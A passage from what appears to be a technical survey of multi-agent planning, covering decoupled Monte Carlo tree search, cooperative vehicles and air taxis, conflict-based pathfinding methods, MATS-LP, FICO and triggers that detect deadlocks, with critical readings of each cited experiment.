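Decoupled UCT lets a search simulate everyone's choices without comparing joint actions. Each node is a state of the whole team, but the program keeps a separate set of visit counts and averages for each agent. Every agent selects its own action with UCT, the program combines these into a joint action, and the return updates each agent's average for the action it took. Kurzer, Zhou and Zöllner (2018), in *Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Hierarchical Monte Carlo Tree Search*, write agent $i$'s average as

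$$Q(s,a^i) = \frac{1}{N(s,a^i)}\sum_{a \,\ni\, a^i} N(s,a)\,Q(s,a)$$

The sum covers all joint actions $a$ in which agent $i$ takes action $a^i$, each weighted in proportion to how often the search has tried it. For eight agents with five actions each, a node needs 40 averages, and the search can go deeper once each agent has tried its five actions.

These averages don't show which combinations work. If simulations of the climbing game are spread evenly, for example, agent 1 again prefers row 3 and the pair misses the payoff of 11. The averages change as the agents choose less evenly, but by then the search may have settled on the safer row.

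The corridor shows a different problem. Suppose A is in cell 2 and B is in cell 4, with cell 3 free between them. If one advances and the other waits, they can finish with a return of 0.69. If both wait, or both advance and the simulator blocks them, they lose a step and can finish with a return of at most 0.62.

| | B advances | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A advances | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| A waits | 0.69 | 0.62 |

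As long as one agent advances in half of the simulations, the other agent's two actions have the same average return, about 0.66. The search may not even discover the better combinations. If both agents try advancing first and break ties in the same way, they get identical returns and keep identical statistics, so they advance together or wait together in every simulation.

Random choices can break this symmetry. Kurzer and colleagues make each agent pick a random action with a small probability, because ordinary UCT is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium when agents choose simultaneously. Once A happens to advance while B waits, the estimated values of both actions rise, and the search can choose that combination more often.

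But if each agent runs its own copy of the search, the copies may produce different solutions. A's copy may have A advance and B wait, while B's copy has the reverse, so both advance. If each copy has the other agent advance, both wait. If each agent picks between the two solutions independently and at random, they both advance or both wait half the time, and lose one step on average before they get past each other. The agents could avoid this by using the same random numbers, as long as they have the same information.

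### Cars that cooperate without communicating

Kurzer and colleagues applied decoupled UCT to cars that can't exchange plans. Each car runs its own search and assumes that the other drivers also care about the group. Its reward is

$$r^i_{\text{coop}} = r^i + \lambda\sum_{j\neq i} r^j$$

where $\lambda$ ranges from 0 for a selfish driver to 1 for a fully cooperative one. The search also uses longer manoeuvres, such as overtaking or making room, and works out the individual lane changes and speed changes within each.

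In one test, two cars drove at 25 metres per second on a three-lane road where parked cars blocked the outer lanes. Over 30 runs per setting, the search with manoeuvres earned higher rewards than the plain one once it had more than about 100 iterations. Looking further ahead made the plain search worse. Its random simulations ended in collisions so often that almost every action looked bad, and the car often braked to a standstill.

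In another test, the search wrongly assumed that an oncoming car would cooperate. A parked vehicle blocked the planning car's lane, and the oncoming car approached at a constant speed without reacting. The planning car went first when the oncoming car was slow and let it through when it was fast. Replanning at every step corrected the mistake in time. Kurzer and colleagues show the cars' paths but give no collision rate, so the test doesn't establish how often this works.

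Real cars can also steer and accelerate by any amount, so UCT can't try every action. In a second paper, Kurzer, Engelhorn and Zöllner (2018), in *Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use progressive widening to add actions for each car during the search. They sort the actions into nine groups, such as "accelerate" or "change lane to the left". The search picks a group before an action within it. Each result also updates similar actions, with a weight of

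$$K(a,a') = \exp\!\left(-\gamma\,\lVert a-a'\rVert^2\right)$$

where $\gamma$ controls how quickly the weight falls with the distance between the two actions. A slightly sharper turn therefore doesn't need entirely new simulations.

The second study used this method to compare two predictions. When a car expected the others to keep their speed, it had to brake hard at a narrow passage and almost stop before merging into traffic. When it expected cooperation, the cars adjusted their speeds slightly and got through. But the other cars actually behaved as predicted in each case, so the comparison shows the benefit of cooperation more than the benefit of predicting it.

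### Aircraft that announce their turns

Yang and Wei (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Computational Guidance with Separation Assurance for Autonomous Urban Air Mobility*, plan for electric air taxis that share a single altitude. Every five seconds, each aircraft chooses to fly straight or to turn left or right at 5 degrees per second. The first aircraft runs its search assuming that all the others will fly straight, then announces its choice. The second plans around that choice, still assuming that the rest will fly straight, and so on. A second round of updates brought little improvement.

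As in Bertsekas's method, the aircraft choose their actions one at a time, but each searches three steps ahead. Each aircraft's tree has only 3³ = 27 action sequences, whereas 30 aircraft have about 2 × 10¹⁴ joint actions in a single step. With so few sequences, 100 simulations can try each one several times, which helps because the simulator adds random errors to speed and turning. If no other aircraft is within 2 kilometres, 30 simulations and two steps are enough.

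The main experiment simulated flights between seven landing sites around New York, in five runs of 10,000 flights each. Yang and Wei counted a loss of separation when two aircraft came within half a nautical mile, and a near collision when they came within 500 feet. They also tested a version that divides the airspace into seven sectors. In this version, aircraft exchange plans only within their own sector and cross between sectors through one-way gates.

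| Per flight hour | With sectors | Without sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of separation | 0.0105 ± 0.0034 | 0.0131 ± 0.0022 |
| Near collisions | 0.000145 ± 0.000290 | 0.000291 ± 0.000357 |

The near-collision figures exactly match one event in 50,000 flights with sectors and two without. A difference of one event can't support Yang and Wei's claim that sectors reduce the risk. Sectors more clearly speed up planning, because aircraft in different sectors don't have to wait for each other's announcements. With 30 aircraft, planning took less than half a second. The detours through the gates added 6 to 20 seconds to a flight.

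When emergency flights planned first and ignored all the others, they arrived 14 to 43 seconds earlier than ordinary flights on the same routes. The announcements therefore also determine who gives way, which the two copies of the search in the corridor could not do.

In a stress test, 10 to 20 aircraft started on a ring and flew towards the opposite side. With the search, less than 1% of aircraft lost separation and less than 0.1% had a near collision, compared with over 90% and over 40% when all of them flew straight. Flying straight is a weak baseline, and Yang and Wei did not test a simple rule such as having everyone turn right, which might also work well on a ring.

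The small number of actions is another limitation. *Self-organized free-flight arrival for urban air mobility*, a 2024 paper on landing air taxis, points out that adding actions would make the search tree grow exponentially. If each aircraft had nine actions instead of three, there would be 729 three-step sequences instead of 27. *Autonomous Decision Making for Air Taxi Networks* (Vesel, 2024) returns to a central controller, which knows every aircraft's position and applies MCTS selectively to conflicts.

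### Uncertain intentions

A wrong prediction wastes only a step in the grid simulator, but it may make real robots collide. Suppose that A is again in cell 2 and B in cell 4, and that a collision ends the episode with a return of −1. Compared with waiting, advancing gains A only 0.07 if B waits and loses A 1.69 if B also advances. A should therefore advance only if it is at least 96% sure that B will wait. If B reasons the same way and neither is that sure, both wait indefinitely.

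Planning for every possible move by the others has a similar drawback. In *Safe and Scalable Real-Time Trajectory Planning Framework for Urban Air Mobility* (2023), each aircraft estimates a region that contains all the positions its neighbours could reach. Avoiding the whole region protects against wrong predictions, but it can rule out useful moves. In the corridor, B can always reach cell 3 on the next step, so A would never enter it.

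*Decentralized Multi-Robot Exploration with Probabilistic Peer Intent and Multi-hop Plan Propagation* (Jamwal, Chebrolu and Kalyanakrishnan, 2026) turns the waypoints that robots announce into a probability map of where they are likely to go, which each robot uses in its own MCTS. Robots also relay plans between robots that are out of direct range of each other. In simulations, both the map and the relaying could improve exploration, but how much each helped depended on the environment and the size of the team.

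Some recent work on keeping aircraft apart replaces the search with a learned policy. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), small drones on fixed routes slow down, speed up or hold their speed based on the positions, headings and speeds that nearby drones broadcast. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) also trains drones to keep their distance using broadcast positions and speeds. The drones in both papers react to how the others are moving and do not need to simulate the others' plans.

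Agents can also agree on a rule in advance. *Separation Assurance in Urban Air Mobility Systems using Shared Scheduling Protocols* (Murthy, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) adapts protocols from computer networks and operating systems to decide when each aircraft may use an intersection. In simulations, the protocols eliminated violations of the separation distance, although flights took longer as traffic increased. When some aircraft ignored the protocols, separation was no longer guaranteed, but flights were still considerably safer than with no protocol.

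## Searching only over the agents that affect one another

In a warehouse with 200 robots, a conflict usually involves only a few of them. A program can search the joint actions of those few and have every other robot follow a simple policy, such as heading for its goal. If the search includes three robots with five actions each, a node has at most 125 joint actions, however many robots are in the building. The search also covers the moves of each robot's closest neighbours, which a robot searching only its own actions would have to predict.

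The program first has to decide which agents to include in the search. With too many, the branching factor becomes unmanageable again. If it leaves out an agent that has to give way, it can't find the solution however long it searches. The oldest methods start by planning for each agent separately, and search jointly only over agents whose plans conflict.

### Grouping agents whose plans conflict

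The separate planning for groups that Standley combined with operator decomposition is called independence detection. It works as follows.

1. The program plans a shortest path for each agent alone and simulates all the paths until two agents conflict.
2. It looks for another path for one of the two that is just as short and avoids the other's current path. If there is none, it tries the same for the other agent.
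3. If both attempts fail, or if these two have conflicted before, it merges them into a group and finds an optimal joint plan for the group.
4. It repeats this, treating groups like single agents, until no plans conflict.

In the corridor with one side cell, A and B each have only one shortest path, so the program merges them and searches their joint actions. Agents that cross an open floor often have many equally short paths, so the second step may settle the conflict without a joint search. The final plan is optimal because each group's plan is the best possible for that group, and other agents can't improve it.

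The joint search still takes exponentially longer as groups grow. For a largest group of $s$ agents, Standley fitted the running time with the curve

$$t = 0.465\,e^{1.14\,s} \text{ milliseconds}$$

which gives 14 milliseconds for a largest group of three, 0.14 seconds for five and 1.4 seconds for seven. If the curve continued to ten, the time would be about 42 seconds. A problem with forty agents in small groups can therefore be much easier than one with ten agents that all depend on one another.

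Standley's tests also show that conflicts may add little to the total path length when a good planner resolves them. On problems with more than 40 agents, the optimal solutions were on average only 4.4 steps longer than the sum of the agents' separate shortest paths. A faster method that plans for one agent after another exceeded that sum by 12.8 steps on average. These averages cover only the problems that both methods solved, so they probably leave out some of the worst conflicts.

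### Widening the search where robots collide

Independence detection plans jointly for two agents' entire trips, even if they meet only once. *Subdimensional Expansion for Multirobot Path Planning* (Wagner and Choset, 2015) describes M*, an algorithm that first appeared in 2011 and widens the search only where necessary. M* searches the joint positions of all the robots, but at first each robot's only option in every state is the next step on its own shortest path, so the search starts as a single line of states.

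When two robots collide, M* returns to the states that led to the collision and considers every action for those two robots, while the others still have one action each. With twenty robots on a grid, such a state has up to 25 successors instead of 9.5 × 10¹³. If one of the two then collides with a third robot while making way, M* considers all of the third robot's actions too. Wagner and Choset proved that M* finds a minimal-cost solution if one exists.

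Revisiting earlier states can repeat a lot of work. Liu and Wu (2022), in *Multi-Agent Path Finding Based on Subdimensional Expansion with Bypass*, point out that M* makes too little use of the several optimal paths a robot may have. Their version uses these alternatives to avoid some of the updates, much as Standley's method looks for an equally short path before merging two agents.

### When to merge two agents

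Conflict-based search resolves conflicts by banning one agent at a time from a contested cell. *Meta-Agent Conflict-Based Search For Optimal Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Sharon, Stern and colleagues, 2012) added a rule that merges two agents once they have conflicted more than $B$ times, and the program then plans for the pair as one agent. It merges agents at their first conflict if $B$ is zero, as independence detection does, and never merges them if $B$ is infinite, which makes it ordinary conflict-based search. Merging helps when two agents conflict on many different paths, because banning them from one cell after another takes a long time.

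*Justifying and Improving Meta-Agent Conflict-Based Search* (Tolpin, 2018) justifies a fixed threshold by comparing it to renting skis. A tourist who doesn't know how long the holiday will last should rent until the next day's rent would bring the total to the price of a pair of skis, and then buy. Suppose a joint search for two agents takes eight times as long as planning for them separately. The program should then resolve seven conflicts separately and merge the agents at the eighth. In the worst case, it does 7 + 8 = 15 units of work when merging immediately would have taken 8, so it always takes less than twice as long as the best choice in hindsight.

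This guarantee requires the program to start from scratch after a merge. The original version merges the agents separately in each branch of its tree, so it may repeat the same joint search many times. On 4×4 sliding-tile puzzles with eight tiles, each treated as an agent, Tolpin's version took 5,481 seconds at a threshold of 94 and the original took 48,409. With six tiles or fewer, the original rule was slower than not merging, whatever the threshold.

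The threshold should also rise with the size of the group, since a joint search for four agents takes far longer than one for two. For this reason, Tolpin's program never merged more than two agents. *On Merging Agents in Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms* (Boyarski, Chan and colleagues, 2022) introduced policies for choosing which agents to merge, and *ODrM* (Ferner, Wagner and Choset, 2013) combined M* with both merging and operator decomposition.

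All these methods need a central planner that knows every agent's position and goal. They also need time to find the conflicts before any agent moves.

### The nearest three agents

MATS-LP (Skrynnik et al., 2024) applies the same idea to MCTS without a central planner. Like M*, it considers all the actions of a few agents and one action for each of the rest. But it chooses those few agents by distance, and the rest follow a learned policy instead of a fixed shortest path.

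The method is for lifelong pathfinding. Each agent knows the map but sees other agents and their current goals only within an 11×11 square around itself. The agents exchange no messages. At every step, each agent builds a model of the map and the agents it can see, treating every other free cell as empty. It then runs its own search in this model.

The policy, called CostTracer, is a small neural network that proposes actions for one agent. One of its two inputs shows the obstacles within view and how far each free cell is from the goal, and the other shows where the other agents are. In training, an agent earned a reward only when it got closer to its goal than it had yet been, so it could not collect rewards by moving back and forth. The network has to be small because the search runs it so often. It has about 162,000 parameters, while SCRIMP, one of the policies that Skrynnik and colleagues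 compared with theirs, has about 9 million.

Before searching, the agent ranks the other visible agents by walking distance. In the search, the agent and the two nearest to it may take any action that doesn't run into an obstacle, which gives at most 5³ = 125 joint actions per node. Every other visible agent takes the action to which CostTracer assigns the highest probability.

*Selection.* The program goes down the tree using PUCT, with the product of the agents' action probabilities as the probability of a joint action.

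In the *expansion* step, the search adds a node at the end of the path and runs CostTracer for every agent in the model. CostTracer provides the new node's action probabilities and estimates each agent's future reward. The node's value $v$ is the sum of these estimates, so an agent that makes way for two others can raise the total.

*Backup.* If the path from the root had $l$ steps, with total rewards $r_1, \dots, r_l$ for all the agents, the return is

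$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{l-1} r_l + \gamma^{l} v$$

with $\gamma = 0.96$. Each joint action on the path keeps a running average, which changes from $Q$ to $(NQ + G)/(N+1)$ after $N$ earlier visits, where $G$ is the return from that point on. (The paper prints $N+Q$ instead of $NQ$, which would not give an average.)

After 250 expansions, the agent takes its own part of the most visited joint action and discards the rest. Its neighbours do the same with their own searches, and every agent starts again at the next step. Two neighbours may each choose an action that relies on the other giving way, as with the separate copies of a search in the corridor.

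### Tests in mazes and a warehouse

Skrynnik and colleagues compared MATS-LP with two learned policies that do not search. PRIMAL2 was designed for lifelong pathfinding in corridors. SCRIMP lets nearby agents communicate but was designed for one-shot problems, so the researchers had to adapt it. They tested all three on 20×20 grids with random obstacles, mazes of up to 30×30 cells and a 33×46 warehouse, in episodes of 512 steps. The table shows how much higher the throughput of MATS-LP was on average.

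| Maps | Compared with SCRIMP | Compared with PRIMAL2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.6% | more than 100% |
| Mazes | 46.2% | 38.8% |
| Warehouse | 15.8% | 27.1% |

The large lead over PRIMAL2 on the random maps is weak evidence that search helps, because PRIMAL2 was made for corridors. The lead over SCRIMP was largest in the mazes, where search should help most because agents in a narrow passage often have to back away from their goals to let others through. But CostTracer also trained on mazes, so search may not account for the whole difference.

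Switching the search off is a better test of its value. In the warehouse, CostTracer alone had little more than half the throughput of MATS-LP. Throughput was even lower when a random policy replaced CostTracer inside the search, so neither part works well without the other. In another variant, each agent searched only its own actions and assumed that all the others would take their most likely ones. This variant fell further behind MATS-LP as the number of agents grew, which suggests that searching the neighbours' actions matters more when agents are more crowded. Skrynnik and colleagues used automatic tuning to choose three agents for the search, but they do not report throughput for two or four.

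Doubling the number of expansions to 500 raised throughput surprisingly little, and halving it to 125 lowered throughput only slightly. The policy probably narrows the 125 joint actions to a handful worth comparing, which takes few expansions.

Each agent took 103 milliseconds to choose an action with 32 agents in the warehouse and 300 milliseconds with 192. SCRIMP took between 25 and 107 milliseconds. The limit on joint actions per node stays the same as the map gets more crowded, but the program must run CostTracer for every visible agent. If the agents are evenly spread, each sees two or three others when there are 32 and about fifteen when there are 192. If every robot has its own computer, 300 milliseconds may be acceptable, but a single computer running the 192 searches one after another would need almost a minute per step.

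### A queue in a dead-end aisle

The nearest agents are not always the ones that need to move. Suppose an aisle is one cell wide, with cell 1 at its closed end and an opening onto the warehouse floor after cell 5. Robot A is in cell 1 and has to get out. Robots B, C and D are queuing in cells 2, 3 and 4, each with a goal one cell further in. A can leave only if the whole queue backs out, starting with D. Suppose also that the policy always assigns the highest probability to a move towards the robot's goal.

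The three agents nearest to A are A itself, B and C. In A's model, D keeps pushing inwards, so B and C can't back away. No joint action brings anyone closer to a goal, so A's search can't find the solution.

However, D also runs a search, which includes D, C and B. If these three move outwards together, A follows its policy into cell 2 and earns a reward. D can therefore discover that it should back out, and so can C, whose search includes the same three robots. B's search leaves D out, so B might not follow until the next step, when the cell behind it is empty. The queue can therefore clear even though D, which must move first, is outside A's search.

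The searches still have to try the right joint action. Suppose CostTracer gives each of the three queuing robots a probability of 0.9 for moving inwards and 0.1 for moving outwards. The probability is then 0.729 that all three move inwards and 0.001 that all three move outwards. As long as the values are equal, PUCT tries the joint inward move more than 700 times before it tries the outward one, but the search has only 250 expansions. MATS-LP adds random noise to the probabilities at the root, which makes such unlikely combinations easier to reach.

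The method has a more serious problem when a fourth robot, E, is in cell 5. Four robots now have to go against their policy, but each search includes only three. E's search includes E, D and C, and even if all three back out, B keeps pushing against A in E's model. Every other robot's search also leaves out at least one of the four, so none of the simulations earns a reward. The queue moves only if the network's value estimates happen to favour backing out or the noise makes a robot do so.

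If the aisle is longer and six robots are queuing, some of them are too far from A to see it. The robot in cell 7 sees only as far as cell 2, so its model doesn't include A and gives it no reason to leave. A can't see that robot either, so it treats cell 7 as empty.

With four robots in the queue, a search over all five robots would have been feasible. The walls leave A two actions and each of the others three, which gives 2 × 3⁴ = 162 joint actions, not many more than the 125 that three robots can have on an open floor. Limiting the number of joint actions, rather than the number of agents, would let the search include longer queues in the places where queues tend to form. M* would include all five robots without any such setting, because each robot that backs away collides with the next one and brings it into the search.

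### Separating the agents that are in conflict

*FICO* (Li, Zanardi et al., 2025) also chooses agents by conflict rather than by distance, but looks only a few steps ahead. It is not MCTS, because it does not build a tree of possible futures or average simulated returns, but its method of selecting agents could be useful in a tree search. At every time step, a central program does the following.

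1. It plans the next $H$ steps of a shortest path for each agent, ignoring the others.
2. It finds all the conflicts in these steps. Agents without a conflict keep their paths, which the other agents must then avoid.
3. It groups the remaining agents. Two agents belong together if both could reach the same cell at the same time within $H$ steps, and overlapping pairs join into larger groups.
4. It replans each group separately, which it can do in parallel because agents in different groups cannot collide within $H$ steps.
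5. If it can't find a plan for a group, it releases some of the nearest conflict-free agents from their paths and tries again.
6. It carries out the first step of the combined plan and discards the rest.

FICO replans with PIBT, the quick rule that LaCAM also uses to move all agents one step. PIBT handles the agents in order of priority. If an agent wants a cell that another agent occupies, the occupant inherits its priority and has to move first. In the aisle, once A has the highest priority, it pushes B, B pushes C, and so on until E moves onto the open floor. All five robots move in the same step, and the program never lists their joint actions.

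The amount of work the selection saves depends on how crowded the map is. Li and colleagues counted the agents that had no conflict within the horizon. The table also shows how many agents still needed to be coordinated.

| Map | Agents | Without conflict | Left to coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 64×64 | 100 | 92% | 8 |
| Random, 64×64 | 400 | 68% | 128 |
| Random, 64×64 | 1,000 | 27% | 726 |
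| Random, 64×64 | 1,600 | 9% | 1,459 |
| Warehouse | 1,000 | 90% | 96 |
| Warehouse | 3,000 | 69% | 935 |
| Warehouse | 6,000 | 22% | 4,697 |

On the random map, when the number of agents grew sixteenfold, the number that needed coordinating grew about 180-fold. Selecting agents therefore saves the most when there are few conflicts, and by itself it does little to reduce the branching factor on a crowded map. For a joint search, the size of the largest group matters more than the total number of agents to coordinate, but these counts do not include group sizes. Eight agents in four separate pairs would need four searches with 25 joint actions per node, whereas eight agents in one group would need a single search with 390,625 per node.

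A longer horizon reveals conflicts earlier, but more agents have conflicts within it, and the groups become larger. In Li and colleagues' tests, solutions kept improving as the horizon grew when there were relatively few agents. On crowded maps, the improvement largely stopped beyond a certain horizon length.

FICO computed its first step for 5,000 agents in a warehouse within 15 milliseconds, 77% and 98% less time than two versions of LaCAM. The comparison favours FICO because LaCAM must finish the whole plan before any agent can move. In lifelong pathfinding with 10,000 agents, FICO's throughput was 59% higher than with PIBT alone. Some of this gain comes from other changes, such as a better way of choosing among equally short paths, so the 59% figure does not measure the benefit of separating the agents.

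Li and colleagues suggest that other planners, such as conflict-based search, could replace PIBT within each group, but they left those tests to future work. MCTS could also replace PIBT if the groups were small enough, and it would not need a fixed limit of three agents.

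## Searching only at some moments

A robot using MATS-LP runs a search at every time step, even while it crosses an empty floor. It could instead follow a rule that takes little computation, such as heading for its goal, and search only when that rule is likely to fail. The test used to choose between the two methods is called a trigger.

A trigger can raise a false alarm, starting a search when the fast rule would have done just as well, or it can miss a step where a search would have done better. Making a trigger more sensitive reduces the misses but adds false alarms, and if conflicts are rare, most of the alarms may be false. Suppose the fast rule fails in 20 of 1,000 steps. A trigger that catches 90% of these failures and also fires in 5% of the other steps starts 18 useful searches and 49 useless ones. The trigger may still be worthwhile, because the program skips 933 searches and misses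 only two failures.

Some triggers for search count the agents nearby, on the assumption that crowding leads to conflicts. Others detect signs that the fast rule has already failed, such as an agent that keeps returning to the same cell. A third kind predicts how well search and the fast rule would each do from the current state and selects the better one.

A trigger that starts the search only when more than six agents are in view misses the conflict between A and B, who stand face to face in the corridor. It also gives a false alarm when seven robots drive in the same direction across an open floor. A trigger that detects stopped agents works in the corridor, but only after A and B have lost a few steps, and it may also fire when a robot is right to wait for others to pass. With an accurate prediction, the search could start before any time is lost.

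Vesel's air-taxi controller applies MCTS selectively to conflicts, but the most informative experiments on triggers switch between other methods. Those experiments show how well a trigger identifies when to switch, but they don't show how much a tree search would achieve at those moments.

### Three triggers on the same maps

*When to Switch* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2023) compared one trigger of each kind. The agents see only part of the map, do not communicate and do not know one another's goals. Each agent has two policies.

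The first policy replans a shortest path with A* at every step and treats the other visible agents as obstacles. If it finds no path, it steps towards the goal. If its next move would return it to a cell it occupied in the last two steps, it waits with probability ½. The second policy is a neural network that learned by trial and error, with a reward for reaching the goal and small penalties for each step and each collision. Neither policy searches over joint actions, so the experiment is evidence about triggers but not about MCTS.

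From watching the agents, Skrynnik and colleagues concluded that replanning covers distance faster, while the learned policy is better at getting agents past each other in confined spaces. They tried three ways of combining the two:

- The crowding trigger uses the learned policy when an agent sees more than six others.
- The failure trigger uses it when A* finds no path or the agent is about to enter a loop.
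- The value trigger has two more networks, which predict the return from following each policy until the end of the episode. The agent picks the policy with the higher prediction and keeps it for 50 steps.

The test maps were 64×64 grids that were not used to train the networks, and each held 50 to 300 agents. Agents disappeared when they reached their goals. The table shows the percentage of problems in which every agent arrived within 512 steps. The averages in the last column seem to give more weight to map types with more maps.

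| Method | Mazes | Random | StarCraft | Streets | Warcraft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning only | 92.4 | 66.7 | 53.3 | 87.1 | 55.5 | 69.7 |
| Learned policy only | 80.4 | 52.8 | 17.3 | 52.9 | 35.3 | 46.0 |
| Crowding trigger | 97.2 | 74.0 | 43.7 | 78.2 | 43.7 | 66.9 |
| Failure trigger | 97.4 | 77.8 | 67.1 | 95.1 | 83.0 | 81.7 |
| Value trigger | 99.4 | 75.4 | 55.2 | 94.2 | 83.8 | 77.9 |

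The failure trigger raised the average by 12 points over replanning alone, even though the policy it switched to was much weaker than replanning when used by itself. A method can therefore be worth using for a few steps even if it is a poor choice for the whole trip.

The crowding trigger did slightly worse than replanning alone. It helped in the mazes and on the random maps, but it lowered success by 9 to 12 points on the other three map types. A likely reason is that it fired when agents were not in conflict. Seven agents in view are probably in one another's way in a maze, but they may have plenty of room in the open areas of a game map or a city. The trigger then switches to the policy that is worse at travelling. A different threshold would probably not have helped much, since Skrynnik and colleagues chose six as the best value on the training maps.

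The value trigger had the best results in the mazes and on the Warcraft maps, but was 12 points behind the failure trigger on the StarCraft maps. Its predictions compare following each policy to the end, but the agent is choosing only for the next 50 steps. In a jam, the learned policy may be better for 20 steps and worse for the rest of the trip, in which case the predictions favour replanning. Choosing more often than every 50 steps made the results worse.

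The value trigger lost its lead as the mazes became more crowded. With 500 agents, the failure trigger still solved more than 80% of the problems, while the value trigger solved about half. PRIMAL2, which was designed for such mazes and has access to the goals of nearby agents, also solved about half.

These triggers were meant to select the more suitable policy, not to save computation. Both policies process every observation, whichever one chooses the move, and the learned policy was the faster of the two in a warehouse test.

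That test used lifelong pathfinding on a 159×61 warehouse map with up to 600 agents. Using the learned policy all the time gave about the same throughput as the failure trigger, and slightly more for some team sizes, while replanning alone did badly. In the one-shot problems, agents disappear at their goals, so replanning becomes more useful as the crowd thins. In the warehouse, agents keep getting new goals and the crowding never eases, so the same method is nearly always suitable and switching methods helps little.

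### Repeated positions

The failure trigger depends on detecting loops, which requires only a short memory of earlier positions. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Hybrid Multi-Agent Pathfinding Based on Shared Exploration Maps*, combined such a test with a crowding trigger. Each agent normally follows a planned path but switches to a learned policy if it has more than four neighbours within range, if it is back where it was two steps earlier, or if the planner finds no move.

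On 40×40 grids with 30% obstacles, the combination solved nearly all problems with up to 64 agents. Without the loop test, it solved about 40% of the problems with eight agents, and the success rate fell to zero as agents were added. With eight agents, the crowding trigger seldom fires because at least five of the other seven would have to be close by. It therefore misses most of the pairs that block each other. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of the loop test, since removing it left agents following the planned path with no other way out of a loop.

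Liu and colleagues also ran MATS-LP on these grids, and it solved 30% of the problems with 16 agents, while their method solved 99%. This is a rare comparison of switching with running MCTS at every step, but the two methods use different policies and MATS-LP was designed for lifelong pathfinding, so the difference can't be attributed to the trigger.

Jain, Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, use a trigger in the opposite direction, to switch a learned policy off. Their program, LaGAT, is a version of LaCAM in which a neural network ranks each agent's possible next cells. The network can lead an agent back and forth between two cells, which slows the search for a plan. After generating each new set of positions, the program compares it with the positions two or more steps earlier. It flags an agent if

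1. the agent has not reached its goal,
2. it is in the same cell as before, and
3. the same agents are in the same neighbouring cells.

The program then returns to the earlier positions and continues planning from there, with the flagged agent ranking its moves by distance to the goal instead. The third condition avoids some false alarms, such as flagging a robot that is waiting in a side cell while a line of others passes, because its neighbours keep changing. Since this happens during planning, the robots never carry out the loop. The program also keeps LaCAM's guarantee of finding a solution if one exists.

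In tests on the densest maps, the deadlock test contributed significantly to lower solution costs, but Jain and colleagues show its effect only in a plot. Their clearest figure is for the whole program, LaGAT, which solved 30 of 32 problems (93.75%) on a dense random map within 30 seconds, compared with 24 (75%) for a recent version of LaCAM. The deadlock test, the network and the network's training all contributed to that difference.

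### Groups that cannot move

A single agent's history does not show whether its neighbours can get out of the way. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PC²P*, therefore look for whole groups that are stuck. Their agents follow a learned policy and exchange messages. An agent counts as deadlocked if it has not reached its goal and its recent positions satisfy

$$v^{t-1} = v^{t-3} \quad\text{and}\quad v^{t-2} = v^{t-4}$$

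where $v^{t-k}$ is its cell $k$ steps ago. This covers an agent that stands still for four steps and one that alternates between two cells. It misses an agent that keeps circling a 2×2 block, because the four positions are all different.

A deadlocked agent and its neighbours form a deadlocked group if every neighbour is also deadlocked or has reached its goal. The program does not intervene while any neighbour is still moving, since that neighbour may open a way out. This should reduce false alarms but could delay help. If the neighbours include everyone in an agent's 9×9 field of view, a passing agent is enough to delay intervention.

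Once the program finds a group, it cuts out a small map around the agents. An agent whose goal is outside this map gets a temporary goal on its path. ODrM*, the version of M* with merging and operator decomposition, then plans joint moves for the group, and afterwards the agents return to their learned policy. Of the pathfinding methods here, this one comes closest to running a joint search only at some moments, although the search is systematic rather than Monte Carlo.

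Li and colleagues measured what the deadlock module adds by removing it. The tests used random maps with 30% obstacles.

| Map | Agents | Success without module | Success with module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80×80 | 128 | 96.5% | 99.5% |
| 80×80 | 192 | 90% | 94% |
| 80×80 | 256 | 67% | 77% |
| 120×120 | 256 | 95% | 99% |
| 120×120 | 384 | 82% | 91% |
| 120×120 | 512 | 42% | 56% |

The module helped in all six settings, and it helped most on the most crowded maps. These figures measure the trigger and the joint search together, so they don't show how well a different trigger would have done with the same search. Even with the module, 44% of the problems with 512 agents remained unsolved.

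### Detection by a language model

A program can also simulate the agents' next moves to look for a deadlock before it happens. *LLMDR* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulates a learned policy for 16 steps. For each agent that never reaches its goal in the simulation, it gives a language model the positions of that agent and the agents around it during the first four steps. It prompts the model to find agents that stand still or wander, group those that are close together and choose a remedy for each group.

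One remedy gives priority to the agent farthest from its goal while the others make way. The other, for groups whose goals are all nearby, has the agents spread out from the centre of the group. PIBT turns these priorities into collision-free moves for the next 16 steps, and then the program checks again. If the model detects no deadlock, the agents carry out the simulated moves.

Seo and colleagues added this method to three learned policies and tested each on 300 problems in a warehouse. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

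| Policy | 16 agents, alone | 16 agents, with LLMDR | 64 agents, alone | 64 agents, with LLMDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHC | 74 | 98 | 1 | 83 |
| DCC | 90 | 96 | 14 | 74 |
| EPH, basic version | 81 | 96 | 6 | 68 |

With 64 agents, the gains are much larger than those from the deadlock module in PC²P, but these policies also had more room to improve. The gains include the effect of PIBT, which is a capable planner by itself. Separating the language model's contribution from PIBT's would require comparing the model with a simple test for repeated positions, using the same remedies after each. The simple test might do nearly as well, because Seo and colleagues found signs that most of the deadlocks were agents standing still. Extending the detection window from four steps to eight did not improve the results.

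The choice of language model affected the number of steps more than the success rate. On a 32×32 map with four agents, DCC alone solved every problem, in 33.2 steps on average. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the detector it took 41.3 steps, and with GPT-4o it took 33.2 again. The weaker model probably reported deadlocks where there were none, interrupting agents that were doing well. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but an episode of 512 steps can still require 32 calls to the model, and Seo and colleagues note that this may rule out real-time use.

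### Changing planners during a run

A slower method may also become steadily less necessary as a program works on a single plan. *LNS2* starts with a complete set of paths, collisions included, and repairs them by replanning for a few agents at a time. It normally plans for these agents one by one, with each new path avoiding the earlier ones as far as possible. *LNS2+RL* (Wang, Duhan and colleagues, 2024) begins with a slower, learned planner that moves eight agents together, and later switches to the faster one-by-one planning.

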